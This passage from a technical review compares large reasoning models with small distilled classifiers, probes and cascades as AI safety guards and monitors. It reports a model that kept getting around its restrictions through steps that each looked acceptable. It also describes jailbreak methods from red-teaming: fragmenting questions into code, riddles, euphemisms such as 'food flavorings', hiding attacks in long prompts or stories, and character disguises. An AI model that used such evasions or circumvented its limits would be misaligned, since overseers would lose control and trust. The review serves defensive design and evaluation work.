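The two claims are compatible if the better choice depends on how many good labels the developer has. A small classifier has little to learn from when labels are few, while the reasoning model can at least apply the written policy. Given tens of thousands of careful labels, the classifier can learn distinctions that nobody wrote into the policy, as Zhan and colleagues' Reddit models probably did. If so, a developer would start with the reasoning model and train a classifier for each risk once its policy had settled and enough labels had accumulated. According to ROOST and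 OpenAI's guide, a classifier trained on only thousands of examples should already do better on its task than the reasoning model.

But labels help only with some kinds of complexity. They can teach a classifier where moderators draw the line between a dark joke and a threat, as long as that line doesn't move, but they can't help with the emailed contract, where the verdict depends on each employer's policy. A model has to read the policy to judge that case, and large models are not as good at this as their advocates assume.

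### How well models apply a long policy

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a study at ByteDance, tests how well models apply a written policy to 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot. Each conversation is paired with three policies. The easiest has about 16 independent rules. The next has about 29, some of which create exceptions to other rules or make them stricter under certain conditions. The hardest has about 33 rules that use invented concepts, which the model has to learn from the policy itself. The model must list exactly the rules that the chatbot violated, usually around six. Some models were also tested on one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already picked out.

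| Exact matches | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

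Exact match is a strict standard, since one wrong rule out of 33 counts as a failure, and an operator who only wants to block or pass a message doesn't need it. GPT-5.5 did fairly well on the independent rules when measured less strictly: its list and the correct list disagreed on 10.3% of the rules that appeared on either. Some of its failures may also be errors in the answer key, because language models wrote the test and voted on the answers, and experts who reviewed a sample agreed with them just over 90% of the time. However, the scores leave out the 7.9% of cases that GPT-5.5 refused to judge.

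This test is stronger evidence for large models than OpenAI's own table. On independent rules, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b performs nearly as well as GPT-5.5 when given one rule at a time. Given a whole policy with exceptions, it almost never gets the full list right, while GPT-5.5 does so about a third of the time. An operator could give the smaller model one rule at a time, but that would take 29 checks per conversation and use up much of the saving. More reasoning also helped GPT-5.5 mainly on the harder policies. On a score that gives credit for near misses, the highest effort setting beat the lowest by 5.5 points on the policies with exceptions and by 14.5 points on those with invented concepts.

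Even so, the large models made some crude mistakes. GPT-5.5 sometimes flagged the chatbot for endorsing a forbidden claim that the chatbot had only quoted or denied. People usually expect this kind of keyword matching from a small classifier.

### Behaviour that nobody had labelled

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case where training examples would not have helped. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods, and they saw behaviour that the company's existing tests had not captured. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. In some runs, each step looked acceptable, but the steps together led to a result that nobody would have approved.

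OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It also added a monitor that reads the whole run as it happens and can pause the run and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

A small guard distilled before these incidents would have had no examples of this behaviour to learn from, whereas an operator can tell a model that reads instructions to look for any attempt to get around a user's restrictions. However, OpenAI does not give the monitor's catch rate or the size of the model behind it. The incidents also gave OpenAI examples it could use to train a smaller model. The episode is therefore a good reason to use a capable general monitor while a system is new, but a weaker reason to keep one permanently.

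### Whether size brings judgment

A monitor of this kind has to follow a long run and notice where it goes wrong. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large models can do this. Human annotators read agents' runs step by step and marked the first mistake in each. The researchers then gave six large models the transcripts and asked each to find the first mistake or report that there was none. The 600 software-engineering runs included 306 failures.

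Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 31.7% of the failed software runs and flagged about 17% of the good ones. GPT-5.5 caught 82.0% of the failed runs, but its precision of 60.9% means it also flagged about 161 of the 294 good runs, or 55%. Neither judge did much better than one that flags runs at random. Finding the first mistake was harder, and the six models' success rates on software runs ranged from 7.2% to 26.8%.

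Opus can also be a strict judge. On runs where agents carried out tasks in a computer terminal, it caught 92.2% of the failures but also flagged about half of the good runs. An operator therefore can't assume that a large judge will be as strict on one kind of work as it was on another.

Failing at a task isn't the same as violating a policy, and large models found safety problems that a simpler check would have missed. Rahman and colleagues had a large model review possible unsafe actions in the context of the whole run, and it confirmed 65, most of them irreversible. A keyword search alone would have missed 77% of these. But a second large model disagreed about how common such actions were. Between 3 and 14 of the runs counted as solved included an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which model judged them.

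Defenders of large judges can reply that these judges had only a transcript and couldn't run the code or open the files. Of the failed software runs, 70.7% ended on a step that looked correct. The agents' own results support this reply. Software agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages showed them what they had missed. Zhang and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 4.7 did better inside a coding-agent program that let it work through a policy in stages. On a subset of their cases, its exact matches on policies with exceptions rose from 33.3% to 41.1%.

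Rahman and colleagues trained a small model called Scout, with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 runs with human labels. It found the first mistake in a run more accurately than the much larger judges, including in scientific work that was not in its training data. They also used Scout to choose the best of several attempts by an agent. On terminal tasks, 90.2% of its choices were successful, compared with 84.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On software tasks, it led the better of two Gemini models by only 0.6 points.

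Scout differs from an ordinary distilled student because the large model that wrote its training reasoning was first given the correct human labels. If Scout had been trained on the large judges' own verdicts, it would have learned their errors too. Its success in an unfamiliar field is encouraging but not typical, since other fine-tuned judges have failed outside the task they were trained on.

### Small models that read a policy

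A small model can also read the policy. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) at NVIDIA trained models of 8 billion parameters to reason about a policy before giving a verdict. They compared these with WildGuard, a guard model of similar size that can't take a policy as input, on standard safety benchmarks and two sets of custom policies. Some of the custom policies contradict the usual rules, for example by allowing slurs in a game.

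| Model | Standard benchmarks, F1 | Custom policies, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.832 | 0.688 |
| 8B model, verdict only | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| 8B model, one sentence of reasoning | 0.841 | 0.854 |
| 8B model, full reasoning | 0.841 | 0.878 |

The four score nearly the same on the standard benchmarks, so an operator who tested only on those would see no reason to avoid WildGuard, but it falls far behind on custom policies. Most of that gap closes even without reasoning, although part of it may be due to WildGuard's different base model. Reasoning raises the score by another 0.033 on average, and by more on the set with contradictory policies, from 0.818 to 0.882. Full reasoning takes about 2.7 times as long as a bare verdict, while a single sentence of reasoning takes about 35% longer than a bare verdict.

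These models were also distilled. They learned from reasoning that DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, wrote after seeing the policy, the conversation and the correct label. Training on about 5,000 examples worked nearly as well as training on the full dataset, and even 500 examples gave an F1 of 0.864 on custom policies. A developer can therefore distil the skill of applying a policy, not only a fixed set of verdicts, and may not need much data.

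However, smaller models are worse at this skill. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trained guards of three sizes to check agents' actions against a policy in the input. Some training examples keep the agent's actions the same but alter the policy so that the verdict changes, which prevents a guard from relying on the actions alone. On the paper's own test set, the 8-billion-parameter guard was right 89.5% of the time and GPT-5.2 was right 76.1% of the time, although GPT-5.2 caught more of the violations (93.8% compared with 82.2%).

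On DynaBench, a benchmark with policies from another team, the order reversed, with GPT-5.2 scoring 83.1% and the 8-billion-parameter guard 76.8%. The smallest guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 82.6% on the researchers' own test but 51.4% on DynaBench, about what guessing would give. *UniGuard* (2026) reports a similar result for another guard of that size. Training it with policy text raised its score from 64.8 to 70.3 on a test with the same type of policies, but barely helped on two other benchmarks. Guards this small seem to learn the type of policy they were trained on without learning to read policies in general.

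An operator can't solve this problem by pasting a policy into a guard trained on fixed categories either. When Feng and colleagues tried this with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, the model caught 2.25% of the violations on DynaBench. An operator who wants a small guard that follows a changing policy needs one trained for that purpose, and should test it on policies unlike those in its training data.

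## The case for screening with a small model and reviewing with a large one

In both arguments so far, one model judges every case. An operator could instead have a small model read everything and a large model read only what the small one passes on. Most messages to a chat service are plainly harmless, and having a large model reason about a request for a pancake recipe wastes money. If a small model can pick out the few messages that need careful judgment, the operator can afford to have a large model review them.

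The small model's task also becomes easier. In the marketplace that lets licensed pharmacies sell prescription medicines, it only has to detect that a listing offers medicine, not decide whether the listing breaks the rules. The large model can then read the policy and check whether the seller qualifies.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the large model never reviews what the small one passes. The dispute therefore narrows to whether a small model can identify the cases that need the large model's review.

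### Three ways to divide the work

A high-recall screen sends every case it flags to the large model and allows the rest. False alarms only lead to a second look, so the operator can set the threshold low and accept many of them.

A two-threshold cascade lets the small model decide the clear cases in both directions. If $s$ is its score for harm, and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the lower and upper thresholds, the rule is

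$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{allow} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask the large model} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{block} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

If the small model decides the cases it is confident about, the large model doesn't need to review obvious violations or obviously harmless messages. But the large model also won't correct the small model's confident mistakes, which can include blocking something harmless or allowing something harmful.

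A learned router is a separate classifier that predicts which cases the small guard will get wrong. It can send a case to the large model even when the guard's confidence is very high, if the guard misclassified similar cases in the router's training data.

### What a screen saves and what it loses

If 1,000 of a service's million messages are harmful, a screen with 95% recall and a 2% false-positive rate flags 950 of them, along with 19,980 harmless messages. A reviewer that catches 90% of the harmful messages among those 20,930 then finds 855.

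Let $f$ be the share of messages passed on, $c_S$ the screen's cost per message and $c_L$ the reviewer's. As a share of the cost of reviewing everything, the cascade costs

$$\frac{c_S}{c_L} + f$$

If the reviewer costs 100 times as much as the screen, this is 1% plus 2.1%, or about 3%. At the prices in the earlier break-even example, the bill for a million messages falls from $2,000 to about $62. The table compares this with some alternatives:

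| Arrangement | Messages passed on | Harmful messages caught | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer reads everything | 1,000,000 | 900 | 100% |
| Screen with 95% recall, 2% false positives | 20,930 | 855 | 3.1% |
| Screen with 99% recall, 10% false positives | 100,890 | 891 | 11.1% |
| Screen with 30% recall, 2% false positives | 20,280 | 270 | 3.0% |

The ordinary screen makes the service miss 45 messages it would otherwise catch. The real loss might be smaller, because the reviewer would often have missed the same messages. An operator who can't accept the loss can lower the screen's threshold and pay about three and a half times as much, which is still cheap.

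A screen also reduces the number of harmless messages that the service blocks. If the reviewer wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages, it will block 49,950 of them when it reviews every message. With a screen, it receives only 19,980 harmless messages and, at the same rate, blocks 999. Its error rate would probably be higher on those, since they look suspicious, but even at 20% it would block about 4,000.

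In the last row of the table, all 1,000 harmful messages are of a new kind that the screen flags only 30% of the time. Overall recall falls to 27%, and even a perfect reviewer couldn't raise it above 30%. The operator would have trouble noticing, because the reviewer's workload falls by only 650 messages out of 20,930 and the cost hardly changes.

### Screening for a topic

OpenAI says it uses small, fast classifiers with high recall to screen for content in domains such as biology and self-harm. Safety Reasoner, its internal policy-reading model, then reviews that content against a detailed taxonomy. In the biology system, the classifier only has to determine whether the content relates to biology.

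Screening for a topic makes the cascade less sensitive to changes in the rules. Suppose the marketplace's screen learned the old rule, which banned prescription medicines. If the marketplace then makes an exception for pharmacies, the screen still flags their listings, but the reviewer reads the new policy and allows them. If the marketplace later bans herbal remedies too, the screen may let those listings through without review. A screen that flags anything related to health products would work in both cases, though it would send more listings to the reviewer.

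The same approach can help with the emailed contract. A small model can probably detect when the agent is sending a document to an outside address, and the large model can then check whether the employer allows it. This works as long as someone can list in advance the kinds of action that might exceed an agent's authority. The long-running model that OpenAI paused was harder to screen this way, because each of its steps could look acceptable on its own.

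People can also hide the topic. In red-teaming at Anthropic, where people try to break a system's safeguards, attackers told the model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". A screen for chemistry might misclassify such a conversation as cooking.

An operator who wants to copy OpenAI's design needs to know the recall of each tier. *ChatGPT agent evals and safeguards*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, quotes a single figure of 84% for the monitor from OpenAI's report on its ChatGPT agent. That figure doesn't help much with the design, because a screen with 84% recall needs different fixes from a reviewer with 84% recall. If 84% were the recall of the reviewer alone, adding a screen with 95% recall would lower the combined recall to about 80%.

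OpenAI has since added another layer, according to a description of the GPT-5.6 safety report by the AI security company NeuralTrust. Classifiers monitor the internal activations of two of the GPT-5.6 models as they generate text. If harmful content seems to be coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. The topical classifier and the safety reasoner still monitor every conversation.

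### Anthropic's cascade

The most detailed public account of such a system is Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). It describes guards against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its safeguards. The guards cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples based on a written set of principles.

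The previous version had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. Attackers got past them by splitting a harmful question into fragments scattered through computer code, or by making the model answer in riddles that looked innocent without the question. The researchers replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the prompt and answer together. Attackers then succeeded about half as often per attempt, but the new classifier cost 50% more to run.

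They then added a first-stage classifier, which cost about a third as much as the reviewer and sent it about 10% of traffic. In the final version, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe on Claude's activations does the screening and sends 5.5% of traffic to the reviewer. For that traffic, the system combines the two scores, giving 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the reviewer.

The researchers paid people to attack all four systems. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

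| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system costs about a fortieth as much as the single classifier. Screening cuts the cost by a factor of about 13, and a newer, better-optimised reviewer cuts it by a further factor of three.

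The probe helps so much because it uses almost no compute of its own. If a screen uses a third as much compute as the reviewer and passes on 10% of traffic, the total is still 43% of the compute needed to review everything, and the screen accounts for more than three quarters of that total. With a probe that passes on 5.5%, the total is about 5.5%. This is an eighth as much, which matches the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

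One vulnerability is too few to support their claim that the final system is the most robust of the four. At the single classifier's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 1.8 vulnerabilities, so finding only one could easily be luck. The figures do suggest that screening did little harm to the system's defences, which is the more useful result for an operator because a screen could easily have created a gap for attackers to use. Expert attackers outside the paid programme did find jailbreaks that worked across most questions on the version with two classifiers, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

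This evidence covers a single well-studied domain. Anthropic set the first classifier's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from earlier red-teaming, then tested the system on more attacks aimed at the same kinds of weapon. Attackers tried new phrasings and tricks, but the classifiers had already trained on the forbidden subject. The results therefore can't show how well the first classifier would detect a kind of harm missing from its training.

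### How a probe differs from a distilled student

Anthropic's probe is also a kind of student, since the researchers trained it on probabilities from a larger classifier, which they had fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. Hard labels from their synthetic data worked about as well, so soft labels brought no clear benefit here. Unlike a distilled encoder, which has to compute its own representation of the text, a probe starts from the representation that a much larger model has already computed.

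At each token $t$, the probe computes

$$p_t = \sigma(w^\top \psi_t + b)$$

where $\psi_t$ is the list of the large model's activations at that point, $w$ is a list of learned weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. For a model with 27 billion parameters, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, or 21,000 times as many.

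Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which a user asks, in a riddle about "sun's fire" and "sea's gift", how to make hydrochloric acid. A small encoder may pick up only the poetic language, but a large model that solves the riddle has to represent the acid somehow in its activations, where a probe may be able to detect it. On about 7,000 attacks from earlier red-teaming, the probe did nearly as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and better than a smaller classifier. The probe and the classifiers made fairly different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often.

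Ordinary training would push a probe that monitors an answer as the model writes it to flag the innocent opening sentences of a harmful exchange, because the label "harmful" applies to the whole exchange. The researchers gave most weight to the points where the probe's harm scores were highest, so that it was not penalised for scoring an innocent opening as harmless. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger it. Attacks succeeded most often when the researchers left out both steps.

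Although a probe has access to a larger model, it still learns its decision boundary from labelled examples, as a distilled student does.

### The Gemini probes

Google DeepMind's work shows how much a probe's performance can depend on its training examples. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on only short prompts and conversations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They then tested the probes on several other kinds of input, including harmful requests hidden among whole code repositories. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

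The table compares the share of attacks missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model that received a written instruction to look for cyberattacks, with the shares for three probes:

| Attacks missed | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe | Attention probe | Simple average probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% | 10.0% | 13.7% |
| Hidden in very long prompts | 6.1% | 3.0% | 87.9% | 99.1% |
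| Built up over several turns | 13.5% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 63.3% |
| Known jailbreaks | 8.7% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 70.5% |
| Rewritten as stories by Gemini | 20.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% | 47.6% |

The simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so one harmful sentence among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens barely changes the result. The attention probe can weight some tokens more than others, but it had learned to do this on short prompts and still missed most of the hidden attacks. The researchers fixed the problem by computing the score over short windows of text and taking the highest. Training on long prompts would also have worked, but it would have cost 22 times as much.

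The selected probe ties with Flash on short attacks but misses twice as many as Flash does when attacks are rewritten as stories. An operator who tested only on short attacks would wrongly conclude that the two were interchangeable.

Kramár and colleagues combined this probe with Flash in a two-threshold cascade. When the probe sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, the pair made fewer errors than either model alone. Sending more prompts to Flash eventually made the results worse, because the probe was better than Flash at some kinds of cases. The paper also describes a cascade that beats Flash at about 2% of its cost. That figure presumably comes from a setting that sent fewer or shorter prompts to Flash, because sending it 8% of prompts of average length would cost at least 8% as much as running it on everything.

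These comparisons have wide margins of error, and they use a score that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. That weighting is sensible for a service where attacks are very rare, but it means a cascade can score well while missing many attacks of one kind. Flash can help with the rewritten stories only if the probe is unsure about them.

### Predicting the small model's mistakes

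An uncertain score shows that the small model may be wrong, but not whether the large model would do better. In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a router to predict both.

Their small guard was the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, and their large one was the 8-billion-parameter version. They first calculated how much a perfect router could gain by using the large guard only when the small one was wrong and the large one right, which happened in 5.09% of their main test set. The small guard alone had an F1 of 0.670 and the large one 0.705, but the pair with perfect routing reached 0.810. The pair beats the large guard by so much because it also keeps the small guard's correct verdicts where the large one is wrong.

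No real router can do this, since it would need the right answer in advance. To train one that predicts when the large guard is needed, the researchers ran both guards on labelled examples and marked those where only the large one was right. Because these examples were scarce, they had a language model paraphrase each training example seven times. The router's input is the small guard's internal representation of the text. When they used a separate encoder's representation instead, the router did well on its training data but badly on new cases, probably because that representation carries no information about which texts the small guard is likely to misclassify.

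The researchers compared the router with an uncertainty rule, which passes a case to the large guard when the small guard's probability of harm is roughly between 0.11 and 0.89. Averaged over six benchmarks, the router had an F1 of 0.496 at picking out the cases that only the large guard would get right, against 0.347 for the rule. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, the router did worse than the rule, with 0.350 against 0.417. Calibrating the small guard, which means adjusting its probabilities to match how often it was right, lowered the rule's average. The researchers point out that even a perfectly calibrated small model gives no information about whether the large one would get a case right.

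Routing with an F1 of only about 0.5 was enough to bring the pair close to the large guard's accuracy with less delay. The router most often chose the large guard for persuasion attacks, the type that most often fooled the small guard.

Lee and colleagues prove a limit on how much a router's mistakes can cost:

$$R_{\text{router}} \le R_{\text{perfect}} + M\sqrt{P(\text{wrong choice})}$$

$R$ is the average loss on new cases, $M$ measures how far the two guards' losses typically differ, and $P$ is the probability that the router picks the wrong guard. A router that picks wrongly 4% of the time adds at most $0.2M$, and an error rate of 1% adds at most $0.1M$. The researchers argue that more training data tightens this limit, which is true if the data resembles the traffic, because $P$ is the router's error rate on that traffic. For a new kind of attack, $P$ could be high however many old examples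 the router was trained on, and the researchers acknowledge that the router depends heavily on representative training data.

### Confident mistakes

A guard's score reflects how a case compares with the harmful and harmless examples in its training data, not how familiar the case is. Suppose a word-count classifier starts at −2, adds 4 for "bomb", and subtracts 1 each for "recipe" and "please". A request for a "bomb recipe please" totals 0, a 0.5 probability of harm, so a two-threshold cascade sends it to the large model. If the writer replaces "bomb" with a slang word that wasn't in the training data, the new word adds nothing. The total falls to −4 and the probability to 0.018, so the cascade treats the message as safe and doesn't send it to the large model.

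In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) saw this happen on a large scale. Their pipeline, GuardChain, checks prompts for fixed text patterns, then runs a lightweight word-count classifier on a CPU. If the classifier's score is between 0.35 and 0.65, the pipeline passes the prompt to a neural network with 130 million parameters.

Any stage of a pipeline that can decide a case alone adds its own errors to the total. On jailbreaks similar to those in its training data, the lightweight classifier had an F1 of 0.968 by itself, and the pipeline sent only 1.9% of prompts to the neural network. The full pipeline scored 0.911, apparently because the text patterns decided 18% of cases and got some wrong.

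The researchers then trained the lightweight classifier on four collections of jailbreaks and tested the pipeline on 3,196 attacks from five others. The text patterns and the lightweight classifier together missed 2,307 attacks. The neural network reviewed the uncertain cases and caught 397 of these, but the pipeline still missed 1,910, or 60% of all the attacks. Only about 670 prompts were sent to the neural network, so at least 1,600 of the missed attacks never reached it.

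The neural network alone caught 97.5% of the same attacks, but this probably exaggerates what the pipeline lost, because the network seems to have trained on examples from all nine collections. It also flagged 42 of the 100 harmless prompts in the test. A 2-billion-parameter model trained only on the four collections caught 66.5%, still well above the pipeline's 40%, and its result is likely a better guide to what a larger model could do with unfamiliar attacks.

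Widening the margin improves the pipeline's results but sends more prompts to the large model. In another experiment, Majhi and colleagues disguised the prompts with swapped and invisible characters. With a margin of 0.05, the pipeline sent 3.6% of prompts to the large model and had an F1 of 0.346. With a margin of 0.35, it sent 34.4% and had an F1 of 0.645, which is still poor. Their main results for disguised prompts are much better, presumably because the classifier used for those results had trained on disguised examples.

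A router trained on ordinary prompts did no better on the disguised ones. It sent only 0.4% of them to the large model, and the resulting F1 of 0.314 was lower than the small classifier's score alone. The router had learned to accept the classifier's high-confidence verdicts, which were reliable on its training data.

### A guarantee and its assumption

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) offers a mathematical guarantee for judges that choose the better of two answers. The user sets a target, for example that the judge should agree with people at least 80% of the time. The system starts with a cheap judge and accepts its verdict if its confidence is high enough. Otherwise the system passes the comparison to a stronger judge, and if no judge is confident enough, it gives no verdict.

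GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with people on one set of comparisons. On the same set, Jung and colleagues guaranteed more than 80% agreement while giving a verdict on almost 80% of the cases, even with judges as small as the 7-billion-parameter Mistral. They did this partly by better estimating a judge's confidence.

The user sets the confidence threshold by collecting a sample of cases that people have labelled and finding how high a judge's confidence must be for its verdicts to meet the target. The guarantee holds for new cases only if they come from the same source as the sample. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) state this assumption explicitly in *SCOPE*, a later method of the same kind, and call it exchangeability. Roughly, it means that if you shuffled the labelled sample together with the new cases, you couldn't tell from the cases which were which. The guarantee therefore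 doesn't cover a new kind of scam that appeared last week, after the sample was collected.

Even when the assumption holds, average agreement is a poor target for safety work because harmful messages are rare. In the earlier example, only 1,000 of a million messages were harmful, so a guard that labels every message safe would agree with people 99.9% of the time. For a useful guarantee, an operator would have to set a separate target for harmful cases, using a sample that contains enough of them.

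### What random audits add

An operator can look for harmful messages that the small model allowed with high confidence by sending the large model a random sample of all the messages the small model allowed. Checking only the borderline ones would take less compute, but it would miss these mistakes because it relies on the small model's confidence scores to choose what to check.

In the earlier example, the screen with 95% recall let through about 979,000 messages. Auditing 1% of them raises the total cost from about 3% of the cost of reviewing everything to about 4%. Only 50 of the messages let through were harmful, so if a million messages is a day's traffic, the audit would include a harmful one about every other day and do very little to raise recall directly.

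The audit can reveal a new kind of harm. Suppose people start sending 1,000 messages a day about a new scam, and the screen catches 30% of them. Of the 700 it misses, about seven end up in the audit, and a reviewer with 90% recall catches six. At a 5% false-positive rate, the reviewer would also flag about 490 harmless messages, so someone would have to find the six among nearly 500. But six similar messages in one day are a clear sign that the screen has a gap, and the operator can use them to start collecting examples for retraining. If there were only ten such messages a day, the audit would take about 16 days on average to catch the first one.

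This works only if the large model recognises the scam. If the large model misses it too, the operator needs people to read part of the sample. An audit doesn't have to delay messages, since the large model can check the sample after they have gone through, as OpenAI already does with some of Safety Reasoner's reviews. But hundreds of harmful messages may have gone through by the time it finds a problem. An operator might accept that for spam but not for instructions on making a weapon.

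## What passes from teacher to student

How many harmful messages get past a small model depends on how much of the large model's judgment it learned in training. Developers usually check this by running both models on the same test cases. If the verdicts match 99% of the time, supporters of distillation infer that the small model has learned to judge as the large one does. Supporters of large models doubt that this inference holds for the cases that matter most.

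### A limit on the student's errors

There is a simple argument for the inference. When a student is wrong, either the teacher gave the same wrong verdict or the two disagreed. Therefore

$$P(\text{student wrong}) \le P(\text{teacher wrong}) + P(\text{student and teacher disagree})$$

The teacher's error rate is hard to measure because someone has to establish the correct answers. A developer can measure how often the student disagrees with the teacher, which is one minus fidelity, just by comparing their verdicts. If the teacher is wrong on 5% of cases and the student disagrees with it on 1%, the student is wrong on at most 6%.

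All three probabilities must be calculated over the same set of cases. Because harmful messages are rare, overall agreement is a poor measure of agreement on them. Applying the inequality to harmful cases alone gives a more useful limit. The student's miss rate is then at most the teacher's miss rate plus the rate at which the two disagree on those cases.

### When the traffic changes

The limit also applies only to the mix of cases in the test. Let $p(x)$ be how common a case $x$ is in the test and $q(x)$ how common it is in new traffic. The density ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ is the number of times more common the case has become. If $D_{\text{old}}$ and $D_{\text{new}}$ are the shares of cases on which the models disagree, then

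$$D_{\text{new}} = \sum_{x:\,\text{disagree}} \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,p(x) \;\le\; \max_x \frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \cdot D_{\text{old}}$$

Suppose a student agrees with its teacher on everything except requests to forge a prescription, where it always disagrees. If those requests make up 0.1% of the test, the developer will measure 99.9% agreement. If they make up 10% of traffic, they are 100 times as common as in the test, and agreement falls to 90% although neither model has changed. If the test contains no such requests, their test frequency $p(x)$ is zero and the ratio of traffic frequency to test frequency has no upper limit. The student could then agree with its teacher on the entire test and disagree on every forgery request in traffic.

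More data of the old kind doesn't help. Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Simple Models for Tabular Data via Augmented Distillation*, prove a related limit that adds the change in traffic instead of multiplying by it. They were interested in synthetic training data, but the mathematics is the same. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D_{\text{new}} \le \hat{D} + \sqrt{\frac{V - \log\delta}{m}} + \lVert p - q \rVert_1$$

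$\hat{D}$ is the disagreement on the $m$ cases used for distillation, $V$ reflects how complex the student is, and the last term adds up how much more or less common each kind of case has become. As $m$ grows, the square root shrinks towards zero, but the last term stays the same. For the forged prescriptions, the last term is about 0.2, so even with unlimited old data, the developer could guarantee only that disagreement stays below about 20%.

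### What a matching score can hide

A student can also differ from its teacher in ways that a comparison of verdicts doesn't measure. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, a position paper from April, calls distillation a "lossy projection". Training makes the student match the teacher on the outputs the developer recorded, for the inputs the developer collected. It puts little or no constraint on anything else, so a matching score doesn't show that the student kept the abilities that made the teacher reliable. Wang lists nine kinds of loss, and four of them matter most for guards:

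| Kind of loss | What can stay the same | What a guard can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Verdicts on a benchmark | Scores that reflect how likely it is to be right |
| Safety boundary | Overall safety score | The line between blocking too much and too little, and resistance to jailbreaks |
| Subgroups and unfamiliar input | Average accuracy | Accuracy for particular groups of people, categories or styles of writing |
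| Rare cases | Performance on common cases | Detection of uncommon harms |

Calibration is especially important in a cascade. Suppose the teacher gives a borderline message a 0.55 probability of harm and the student gives it 0.95. Both verdicts are "unsafe", so fidelity is perfect. But a cascade that blocks everything above 0.9 without review will block this message on the student's score, whereas the teacher's score would have sent it to the reviewer.

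Wang runs no new experiments, and much of the paper's evidence comes from image classifiers, code models and general assistants. This evidence shows that these losses can happen, but not how often they happen in guards. Wang also accepts that a narrow, low-risk task with stable inputs needs little of this accounting, and that some differences between student and teacher are improvements, such as when the student refuses fewer harmless requests.

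### Students that could match their teachers but don't

A student can differ from its teacher even when it is large enough to copy it perfectly. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* by giving the student the same architecture as the teacher. On an easy task, recognising handwritten digits with a very small network, the student agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images. On a harder task with 100 kinds of object, agreement stayed below 80% even after they added 50,000 synthetic images to the training data.

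In a simpler version of the experiment, the student agreed with the teacher on only 79% of its own training images after a normal training run, and on 83% after a run about 17 times as long. Agreement reached nearly 100% only when the student's starting weights were more than a third of the way from random values to the teacher's. A developer can't do this when the student is smaller than the teacher. Stanton and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is the training process, which settles on a solution unlike the teacher's.

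They also trained students to copy a different teacher, and these students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did. Two models can therefore agree often because both are right on the easy cases. For instance, two guards that are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of cases, even if they are unrelated.

These percentages would probably be higher for a guard, because two models agree by chance more often when choosing between two labels than among 100. However, Stanton and colleagues also found low fidelity in a film review sentiment test. Fidelity is still worth having, because when they distilled several teachers into one student, the most faithful student was always the best calibrated, though not always the most accurate. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found a stronger link on small datasets, where students that matched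 their teachers more closely also gained more from distillation, although none matched perfectly.

### Where the losses fall

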